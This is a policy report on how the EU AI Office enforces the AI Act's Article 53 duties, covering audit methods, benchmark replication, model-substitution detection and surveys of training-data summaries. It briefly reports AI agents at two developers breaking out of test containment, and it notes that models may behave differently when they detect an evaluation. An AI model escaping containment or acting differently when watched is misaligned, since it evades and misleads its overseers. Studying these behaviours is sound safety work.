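Under the regulation, the Commission can ask for access to a model through a programming interface, as well as for its source code, its weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also set minimum speeds and volumes for this access, which matter because an evaluator who needs a million answers cannot get them through an interface that allows a few hundred a day.

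The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the evaluators' activity. With those logs, the provider could read the test questions, work out what the evaluators suspected and perhaps adjust the model before the evaluation ended.

This list does not mention training data, but it is open-ended, and access equal to that of employees might extend to data stores that engineers use every day. However, the provision concerns access to the model, so a provider could argue that it does not cover the data. The AI Office could check a public summary more directly by using Article 91 to demand the data inventory the provider used to compile it.

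The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation, choosing them through an open call, a standing list or public procurement, or directly from the scientific panel. When it assesses their independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources they share with a provider, and their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract counts against an expert but doesn't automatically exclude them. A stricter rule might leave few candidates because, according to Christoph, the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models is thin. The provider can object to an expert if it gives reasons, and the Commission can end the appointment if it loses confidence in the expert's independence or protection of secrets.

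### How a provider can defend itself

Before the Commission orders a corrective measure, a provider normally has at least ten working days to comment, under general EU product rules that Article 94 applies to these cases. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes that only supply evidence. A provider can also ask for more time if it gives its reasons before the deadline.

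After receiving the preliminary findings, the provider can see the documents they mention, with other parties' business secrets redacted. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole file unredacted, except for the authorities' confidential and internal papers, but they may not share the contents with the provider. If the Commission relies on a competitor's description of how it filtered its data, for example, these advisers can challenge the comparison without revealing the competitor's method to the provider's engineers.

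The Commission may use its investigative powers before it opens formal proceedings. It can also order interim measures at that stage, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence suggests a breach. An incomplete copyright policy would hardly justify such measures. The Commission can reopen a case that it closed relying on incomplete or misleading information.

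The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. If a provider published its summary a year late, in September 2027, the Commission could fine the provider until September 2032, or until September 2037 if it kept investigating. A provider that destroys its records after a year or two may therefore have trouble defending itself.

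### The requests of August 2026

The Commission used its new powers for the first time three weeks after they took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. On 1 September, Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* reported public confirmation that the requests had gone to dozens of companies.

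Some requests concerned security and went to developers of the most advanced models, weeks after AI agents had broken out of tests at two companies. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. These questions fall mainly under Article 55. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but she told Euractiv that some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

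The Commission also asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. It selected companies that had not published the training data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. In May, Christoph had suggested that the AI Office instead question every signatory of the Code of Practice to establish a baseline. The Commission's choice makes sense for a small office, since these companies had given it the clearest reason to act. But it could miss a company that answered the informal questions and published a plausible but false summary, so the replies will be more useful for examining companies that disclosed too little than for checking the accuracy of published summaries.

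Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes broader requests than Euractiv does. He says they showed that the AI Office expected providers to have checked whether their models fall under the rules, written the necessary documentation, appointed a representative, and signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55. If he is right, some requests touched on all the main duties for general-purpose models.

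The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company need not answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer and can follow up with a formal decision that makes an answer compulsory. Euractiv describes a similar process under the AI Act, in which the Commission can send another request if a company does not reply, and the company then risks a fine if it still does not answer. But Article 91 does not distinguish between simple and compulsory requests, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with either, so a company could be fined for ignoring the first letter.

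An answer to a formal request is better evidence than a blog post or a remark in a meeting. If a provider tells the AI Office in such an answer that its crawler skipped every website that had opted out, officials have a dated statement to compare with the provider's public summary, what it tells customers and any records that emerge later. The provider also risks a fine if the statement is false. But officials who have not seen the crawler logs still cannot tell whether the statement is true.

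The deterrent effect of a fine also depends on the chance of detection. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros, the maximum fine is 300 million. If the company believes there is only a 1 per cent chance that anyone will discover a false answer, the expected fine is at most 3 million euros, which could be less than the cost of admitting to a large copyright infringement. To raise that chance, the AI Office would have to demand the underlying records, at least from a sample of companies.

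### What followed

In October, the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two American developers whose agents had broken out of tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that, before sending them, the AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Commission asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessment and security. In November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) summarised a news report that the Commission also wanted to know about claims that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

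By early December, the Commission was preparing formal proceedings that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, which happened during testing, because the Act exempts research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This dispute should not affect most Article 53 cases, since the duties in that article concern models already on the EU market.

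The Commission has announced no comparable follow-up to the copyright requests, and no fine under Article 101. The companies may have answered adequately, or the security incidents may have taken up the AI Office's time. Some companies may have invoked the August 2027 deadline for older models. The law firm WSGR advised providers to work out which of their models qualify for the later deadline and to document their reasons. If many companies rely on that deadline, the AI Office will have to check those reasons before it can ask about missing summaries.

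### Staff and expert advice

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A Commission official gave slightly different figures in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026): 145 people in the AI Office, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. If the 34 compliance staff did nothing else, there would be about one for each company that received copyright questions. Carefully comparing one large provider's summary with its data inventory could occupy several of them for weeks.

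The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them went to the safety and compliance teams, those teams would have 110 people. The think tank Pour Demain, whose estimate Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for strong enforcement, so it has reason to recommend a high number. But the AI Office also supervises many AI systems, and that work will draw on the same staff.

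Outside experts can help with some of this. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and in June 2026 the Commission appointed the scientific panel, which contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. At its November meeting, the panel discussed initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and loss of control. These topics are more relevant to Article 55 than to Article 53. To reconstruct a list of scraped domains, an inspector needs data engineers and copyright licensing specialists.

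### Complaints and whistleblowers

The AI Office also relies on people inside and outside a company to notice problems. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* describes how firms that build on a general-purpose model can complain about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. They must identify themselves and sign a form. Under *Article 89*, the complaint must describe the facts, name the provisions concerned, and explain why the firm thinks the model provider broke them. These firms can see whether the provider's documentation is missing or wrong, but they may hesitate to complain about a supplier they depend on.

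Anyone can use a separate general complaints tool, which is not anonymous either. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the tool covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. A photographer who believes a provider ignored her opt-out seems to have no official channel designed for her complaint, because she doesn't build on the model and her complaint is about the training of a model rather than an AI system.

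The whistleblower tool, which the Commission launched in November 2025, may be the most useful of the three channels for Article 53, because an engineer who prepared the training data can say whether the public summary omits a source. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and managers among those who can use it, anonymously if they wish. Legal protection against retaliation has applied only since August 2026 (Digital Watch, *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*). In a small data team, the details of an anonymous report could still reveal who wrote it. The AI Office would also need to request the relevant records to confirm a tip.

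### Dialogue or penalties

Supporters of dialogue can point out that the rules are new and partly unsettled, for example on which opt-out protocols providers must follow. A provider may be more candid about a weakness if it does not expect a fine, and officials can get a document corrected in weeks instead of years in court. Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative. The Commission told Soares that it intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers even after it gained its new powers.

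Critics worry that companies will learn to treat the duties as optional. Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use them with confidence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind that appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. In November, Pour Demain and two other organisations, with two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, asked the Commission to use its full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, such as those about computation and evaluation results, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

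Christoph cites the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as a precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months after the law's main duties took effect for the largest platforms, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. It imposed no fines in the first year, but in Christoph's view companies that had treated compliance as a formality began to take it more seriously. The team enforcing that law had more staff than the AI Office and years of experience with competition cases, so the AI Office might struggle to match its pace. The AI Office also faces political pressure. Soares reports that US President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an 890 million euro fine for Google under another law.

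The critics have the stronger case on the public summary. A company can fill in a form without first resolving a difficult technical question. The duty had applied to new models for more than a year when the Commission had to write to over 30 companies about missing forms or unanswered questions. Dialogue is more useful where the standard is unclear, as with opt-out protocols, but its results are usually confidential, so outsiders cannot judge whether it changed anything. The copyright requests will be easier to judge because anyone can check a company's website for a summary.

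## Checking the technical documentation against records and the model itself

An auditor with a provider's technical documentation can start by checking the arithmetic, because several of the figures depend on one another. The auditor can then rerun the reported tests and find out whether the documentation describes the model customers receive. The same methods work for the information downstream providers get, because it repeats part of the documentation.

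### Checking whether the figures agree

The first check uses the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. About two of the six, a multiplication and an addition, go into predicting the next token, and the other four into calculating how to adjust the weights. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

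The auditor compares this figure with the computation the provider reports. Given the Commission's 30 per cent margin, any reported figure from about 5.0 × 10²³ to 9.4 × 10²³ would be consistent with it. A reported 7.2 × 10²² might only be the result of a misplaced decimal point, but it would put the model below the 10²³ threshold at which the rules normally begin to apply.

To check the energy figure, the auditor needs to compare it with that of a similar model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual survey of what AI companies publish, includes one. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported 6.00 × 10²³ operations and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours. At the same rate, the model in the example would use about 680,000 to 910,000 kilowatt-hours. Newer processors do more work per kilowatt-hour, so half that amount would be plausible,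 but 70,000 would need an explanation. The provider might have counted the energy used by the processors and left out cooling, but that alone would not explain a tenfold gap.

The auditor can also check the figure against the public summary of training content, where 15 trillion tokens falls in the top band, above 10 trillion. If the summary gives the middle band instead, the figures may still agree, because a provider can train on the same text more than once. For example, 5 trillion tokens used three times count as 15 trillion in the formula. The auditor should ask how many times the provider trained on each source.

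The formula suits ordinary pre-training but can give the wrong result for sparse models and reinforcement learning. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Meta's Llama 4 Scout uses 17 billion, according to the launch announcement reproduced in Willison (2025), and an auditor who used the total number instead would get a result several times too high. Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training rewards the better ones, adds computation for text that may not appear in the token count.

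Generating synthetic training data adds to the computation. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters that wrote 1 trillion tokens of training text would use 2 × 10²³ operations, more than a quarter of the total in the example. This computation can count towards the higher threshold but not the lower one, so the auditor has to know which count the provider used. Costs give some idea of how much work happens outside the main run. Wan and colleagues report that IBM estimated it spent 10 million dollars on its Granite 3 8B model, including 2 million on the final pre-training run.

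A provider's figures can be consistent with each other and still be false. A provider that wanted to hide the size of its training run could make up a number of tokens and calculate the other figures to match, and an auditor would need the company's hardware records to detect this. Outsiders can seldom check even whether the figures are consistent. Of the 13 companies in the survey, only IBM and Writer published both the computation and the energy used for their final training run.

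### Repeating the reported tests

Test results are easier to check from outside, since anyone who can use the model can rerun a public test. If a provider reports that its model solves 65 per cent of a set of school maths problems, the auditor needs the exact prompts, because a model may do better if the prompt includes a few solved examples or the model has room to reason before it answers. The auditor also needs to know how many attempts the model had at each problem, which tools it could use, and how the provider decided whether an answer was right.

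Chance affects the score too. The software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran Meta's Llama 3 8B four times on a well-known set of such problems. It averaged 65.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so a repeat score of 61 per cent would not contradict a reported 65.

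Setting the software to always choose the most likely token removes the random draw, but some variation remains. When Cai and colleagues did this with 100 prompts on two open models, the output of commercial services never exactly matched that of the copies the researchers ran themselves. They attributed this to differences in hardware and software. Short tests add further uncertainty. On 200 questions, a model with a true success rate of 50 per cent will usually score between 43 and 57 per cent. An auditor should decide before the test how large a difference would count as a failure, to avoid the temptation of choosing the threshold after seeing the results.

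Most providers publish too little for an auditor to repeat their tests properly. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published test results for their main model's capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM also released the code and prompts. For the other ten, an auditor who got a different score could not tell whether the provider had exaggerated or had asked the questions differently. The AI Office could settle this by requesting the prompts.

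None of the 13 adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Benchmarks circulate on the web, where crawlers collecting training data can copy them. A model trained on the answers can score well without being able to solve similar problems, and repeating the test will reproduce the inflated score. An auditor can search the training data for the questions or, without access to it, write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the model scores 90 per cent on the old questions and 70 on the new ones, its performance for customers will probably be closer to 70.

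A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. It might refuse a dangerous request that looks like a safety exercise but comply with a similar one from a customer. Auditors can make their tests resemble ordinary work and compare the model's behaviour on obvious and disguised versions of the same task. These methods reduce the problem but cannot rule it out, because the model may respond to clues the auditor has overlooked.

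### Confirming that the tested model is the one on sale

A genuine test result can give the wrong impression of a product. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick with open weights and announced a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score came from an "experimental chat version", not the model Meta had released. Within days, LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to voters.

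LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers in these comparisons were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The standard version, which anyone could download, ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

Meta had a partial defence. As heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta entered the model under a name that included the word "Experimental". But Meta did not say that the score did not apply to the downloadable model. If a provider now put such a score in its Article 53 documentation under the name of the released model, an auditor would have good reason to call the entry false.

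Meta had also tried many versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 27 private Meta models on LMArena in the month before the release, and 43 including those on LMArena's image leaderboard. Picking the version with the highest score inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If 27 equally good versions take a test whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top score will on average be about 20 points too high. The auditor should therefore ask for the results of every version the provider tested, and for the hash identifying the weights that produced the published score.

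A closed model is harder to identify, because the auditor sees only an interface and the company can change the model behind it at any time. To save money, the company might send some requests to a smaller model, or to a compressed copy that stores each weight with fewer digits. Cai and colleagues examined the tests an outsider might use to detect these substitutions.

| Test | What the auditor does | Result |
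|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Trains a program to tell two models apart by their text | About 50 per cent accuracy on compressed copies, the same as guessing |
| Identity questions | Asks the model what it is | Models named their family at best, and a hidden instruction could make them name another |
| Comparison of samples | Tests whether two sets of answers could come from the same model | No better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from a compressed copy |
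| Benchmarks | Compares scores with those of the genuine model | Compressed copies usually scored about the same |
| Token probabilities | Compares the probabilities the interface returns with those of a reference copy | The most sensitive test, but many interfaces do not return them |

These tests work better when the substitution is cruder. In earlier research, the same kind of style classifier told different companies' models apart about 98 per cent of the time. But a dishonest seller can watch for well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, so an auditor should mix in new ones.

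The company TokenRhythm Technologies has since published a more sensitive test, *API-TAIL* (2026). The auditor runs a copy of the claimed model and measures how improbable each of the service's answers is under that copy. Honest services use different temperatures and other settings, which shift all the answers together, so the method first finds the single temperature that best fits the whole batch. It then counts the answers whose improbability still exceeds the expected value by more than three standard deviations, and raises an alarm if there are too many.

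With 200 requests, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent for each of 26 apparently honest services. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 trial settings. It never did so in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. Even when that release supplied a quarter of the answers, the test detected it only 7 per cent of the time. This is a problem for an audit, because leaving customers on the previous release is one of the likelier ways for a product to stop matching its documentation.

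*API-TAIL* also requires the weights of the claimed model. Outsiders don't have the weights of a closed model, but the Commission could demand them under its July 2026 implementing rules and run the comparison itself.

Some firms buy access to a model through a reseller rather than from its provider. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Of the 24 services they tested, 11 failed an identity check based on each model's characteristic answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent on medical exam questions through Google's own interface and about 37 per cent through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that such checks can suggest that a model has been substituted but can't prove it. The findings give no reason to suspect the providers, but a downstream firm that buys through a reseller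 may hold accurate documentation for a model it isn't using. An auditor should check how the firm connects to the model before blaming the provider for a discrepancy.

Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware. Some processors can run a model in a protected area and issue a signed statement of which software and weights they loaded. An auditor could compare this statement with the hash in the technical documentation. In a trial with 64 simultaneous requests, running the model in the protected area reduced the text produced per second by less than 3 per cent. However, the auditor has to trust the chip manufacturer, and the provider has to agree to use the hardware, which is probably the greater obstacle.

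### What different kinds of access allow

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only send questions and read answers will miss too much. They can try only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs, so finding no failures proves very little, although a single failure is enough to prove that a fault exists. They also cannot study the parts of a product separately. If a chatbot declines to explain how to make a weapon, the model may have refused or a separate filter may have blocked its answer, and a customer who receives the model without the filter needs to know which.

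With white-box access, the auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and so search for failures far more efficiently. The auditor can also train the model a little further, which sometimes brings back dangerous abilities that the developer tried to remove. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may flatter its users' political views. An auditor can question the model and collect conversations in which it doesn't flatter them. But if the auditor examines the model's internal computations and cannot tell from them whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that it won't.

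"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, training data, documentation, staff methods and internal test results. This is the most useful kind of access for Article 53, because the weights contain no record of the training data or the electricity used.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more value on black-box access, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests show how the system behaves in use, work on any design, and expose fewer secrets. This view is largely compatible with that of Casper and colleagues, since it leaves open when auditors need more access. Well-designed black-box tests can check much of what downstream providers are told about capabilities and limitations, because most customers use the model through the same interface. Querying the model is not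 enough to verify the entries on data, computation and energy.

Companies have sometimes claimed that black-box tests can do more than this. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google said that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Even if it were true, it would apply only to performance, and the technical documentation has to describe other things as well.

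The serious objection to deeper access is security. Someone who copies the weights has the whole model, can remove its safeguards, and could sell it to a competitor. Casper and colleagues acknowledge the risk and propose three kinds of protection. The provider can keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors run their analyses through an interface, perhaps after developing them on a mock version of the model. Auditors can work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. The law can also bind auditors to confidentiality and exclude those with conflicts of interest, as it does for auditors of company accounts.

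None of these is complete. An auditor could reconstruct the weights from the results of some calculations that look harmless, so Casper and colleagues want developers to be able to object to a particular request and have someone else decide. But employees already handle the same secrets, and competitors regularly try to hire them. With proper precautions, an auditor need not be a greater risk than an employee.

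Some of this has since become more practical. The secure hardware that Cai and colleagues tested can confirm which model is running and keep data confidential while it runs. The Commission's implementing rules now make clear that an official evaluator can access a model's internals, but an independent auditor without the Commission's backing still needs the provider's consent.

### What developers publish

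Most people will never see the confidential technical documentation, so researchers have measured what companies make public. In June 2023, a team at Stanford University scored ten developers against requirements in the European Parliament's draft of the Act, and none met them all. The final text differs from that draft, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers and others began later that year, is more useful. For the December 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues set 100 yes-or-no criteria, of which 34 concern the data, computation and other resources behind a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its distribution and use. They invited 23 companies to submit reports, and seven did. That is 30 per cent, down from 74 per cent a year earlier, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).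 The researchers compiled reports on six more companies from public sources. Two people scored each criterion independently and agreed in 89.4 per cent of cases. The companies could then contest the results, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average had been 58 in 2024, but the researchers had since changed 91 of the 100 criteria and made several of them stricter, so the fall exaggerates any change in the companies' behaviour. Some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer published the computation and energy figures it had given the year before.

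Companies disclosed least about their data. They scored an average of 15 per cent on the five criteria for the data's basic properties, such as its size and mix of languages, and eight of the 13 companies met none of these criteria. They scored 31 per cent on how they acquired the data, and only IBM named its sources of licensed data. Publishing a model's weights did not guarantee more openness about other matters, since Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all released open models but scored in the bottom half.

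A company with a low score may still comply with Article 53, because the Index covers only public information and the technical documentation goes to the authorities on request. xAI, for example, may have excellent documentation that nobody outside the company has read. The Index also gives a point for a disclosed figure without checking whether the figure is true, and it gives a point to a company that says it lacks the figure but names the supplier that has it. This is reasonable in a survey of openness, but an auditor would then ask the supplier for the figure.

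Companies that had signed the Code of Practice scored 11.2 points higher on average than the others, mostly because they published more about how people may use their models. Wan and colleagues do not attribute the difference to the Code, because it came out halfway through their work and the Commission could not yet impose fines. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, also helped write the Code, which makes their caution somewhat more credible.

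### Automated compliance checks

Software can do part of this work. Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to search for disclosures by the six companies that had not submitted reports. For five of the six, the agent found more disclosures that the human researchers had missed than the reverse. People did better on data and computation, where the answer was usually deep in a few technical documents. They also had to discard findings that only looked relevant.

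Commercial and free tools offer to assess compliance. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of them. Most are questionnaires that ask about a product and return a report on the rules that apply to it. Seven of the 12 covered Article 53, and ten covered the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses. "Covered" here means only that the article appeared in the tool's questions or results.

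None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. If a provider falsely declared that it had a copyright policy, the tool would have no way to detect it. Tao and colleagues also collected 48 reports from eight of the questionnaires and found that on average 65 per cent of the sentences contained words such as "may" or "likely". Some of that caution is justified, but the reports often did not identify which missing fact would settle the matter. One chatbot in the study wrongly classed a product as prohibited when running on one OpenAI model, but correctly classed it as high-risk when running on a newer one. These tools may help a small firm find out which articles to read, but their reports are not evidence that the firm complies.

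Two academic tools in the study use evidence rather than answers to questions. COMPL-AI turns the Act's requirements into benchmark tests and scores a model on each, for example on its resistance to cyberattacks. An auditor could use these scores to check a provider's claims about its model's capabilities, taking the same precautions about prompts, leaked questions and versions as with any other test. The scores would not show whether the provider described its data accurately. The other tool, AI Compliance Verifier, compares a model's documentation with checklists derived from the Act. This is closer to what an Article 53 audit needs, but the tool covers the documentation rules for high-risk systems, not Article 53.

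*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) presents 43 automatic checks for firms that build products on a model. The checks run whenever a firm updates its product and mainly cover the duties on high-risk systems. In trials on two products, they found everything that a manual expert audit had found, with about 75 per cent less labour.

One of the checks, which concerns Article 53, verifies that the model provider's public summary of training content exists and that a computer can read it, on the grounds that the firm relies on this summary and cannot inspect the training data. The check would automatically catch a missing summary, but it would pass a summary that left out half the sources.

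### What downstream providers receive

The information for downstream providers is harder to survey than the public summary because much of it may reach customers privately. In the Index, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI met none of the four criteria for information about the model, the simplest of which covers basics such as its size, architecture, and types of input and output. These companies may have told their customers more. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored far higher than the rest, perhaps because business customers ask for more information before they buy. Wan and colleagues counted only public information, and Tao and colleagues studied tools rather than the documentation itself, so neither study shows whether customers receive what Annex XII requires.

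To measure that, researchers would have to collect the documentation from the customers. They could recruit firms of different sizes, since a bank with a large contract may get answers that a start-up paying by credit card does not. They could score each firm's documentation against Annex XII, and would then test the model to see whether the stated capabilities and limits held for the firms' products. They could also have every firm send its model provider the same question, such as how reliably the model reads CVs in Polish, and record which providers answered within the Code's 14 days and whether large customers got better answers than small ones.

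## What surveys of the published training-data summaries found

Article 53 requires providers to publish only one document, the public summary of training content, so it is the easiest to compare across companies. Most of the evidence comes from Dick Blankvoort and Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Maximilian Gahntz of the Mozilla Foundation. They devised a scoring method and tried it on five documents in January 2026. The lab has since kept a public table of the summaries it finds.

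### The scoring method

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) turns the AI Office's template into 242 questions. The field for the provider's name and contact details becomes four questions: whether the summary gives a name, whether the name identifies a particular organisation, whether there are contact details, and whether these lead to a dedicated contact point. A sufficient answer scores 1, a partly sufficient one 0.5, and a missing or unusable one 0. The calculation excludes questions that don't apply, so a provider that ran no crawler doesn't lose points for not describing one.

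The assessors multiply each score by a weight from 1 to 25, according to how much they think the information matters. Writing a date in the right format is worth 1 point, while each of the four questions about the list of scraped domains is worth 25.

Each question also belongs to one of six dimensions of quality. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score, which reflects how well the summary provides the required information. Accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score, which reflects whether readers can find the information and understand it well enough to act on it. A score of 95 per cent or more earns an A+, 90 an A, 80 a B+, 75 a B, 60 a C+, 50 a C, 40 a D+ and 25 a D, and anything lower earns an F.

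### The first five documents

In January 2026, the researchers searched the web, model repositories, companies' legal pages and technical reports. They first looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They did find four summaries from smaller developers and a Microsoft document that resembled the template.

| Model and provider | Transparency | Usefulness | Main faults |
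|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.90% (A) | 97.14% (A+) | Some irrelevant information |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct (SpeakLeash) | 88.02% (B+) | 71.11% (C+) | Sends readers to other papers for details of datasets |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 86.97% (B+) | 94.74% (A) | No contact details for the company itself, no version number |
| SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) | 82.50% (B+) | 86.01% (B+) | A field on synthetic data missing, web page hard to save |
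| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.30% (D) | 24.54% (F) | Whole sections missing, answers that don't fit the questions |

Microsoft answered one question in its document about its data sources with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". But the document's low grades need qualification. It was called "Data Summary" and did not mention Article 53, so Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether Microsoft meant it as the required summary. Microsoft had also released Phi-4 in December 2024, so no summary was due until August 2027.

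The leading developers had published only a few sentences about their training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an article by a European think tank, reproduces the passages for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's new models. OpenAI's was one sentence mentioning public internet data, data from partners, and data from users, trainers and researchers. All three companies had signed the Code of Practice. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told Euractiv in January that they were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not reply. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that the Commission said it was willing to impose fines if necessary, but was still assessing whether the newer models already had to comply.

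*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), a magazine article published in March, argued that if small teams could complete the template, rich companies could too. The comparison is not quite fair, because the small teams had less to report. Apertus and SmolLM3 used public datasets that their developers could name, while a large company may also have its own crawlers, licences and user data. Still, a company that runs a crawler can use a short program to produce a ranked list of domains from its records, so the workload alone can't explain why the large companies published nothing.

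### From five documents to eighty

The large companies published their summaries around 2 August 2026, when the Commission's powers took effect. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) appeared on 7 August. Its average grades were mostly C for transparency and lower for usefulness. On 2 December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* website listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models that the lab thought should have a summary but for which it had found none. The share of listed models with a summary hardly changed, from 66 per cent in August to 63 per cent in December, because companies kept releasing new models.

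The 80 summaries come from 28 providers. Microsoft published 20 of them, some for models such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, which date from 2023 and do not need a summary until August 2027. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many summaries the law already required.

Of the 64 graded summaries, 46 received a C or C+ for transparency and 13 received a B+ or better. Usefulness grades were lower, and 27 summaries scored below a C. The table compares some of the providers.

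| Provider | Summaries found | Transparency grades | Usefulness grades | Models listed as missing a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A+, A | A+ | 0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | A, B+ | A+ | 0 |
| OpenAI | 7 (6 graded) | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 9 (8 graded) | C, one C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| xAI | 2 | C+, C | C | 0 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
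| ByteDance | 4 | C | D+, one D | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ | 0 |

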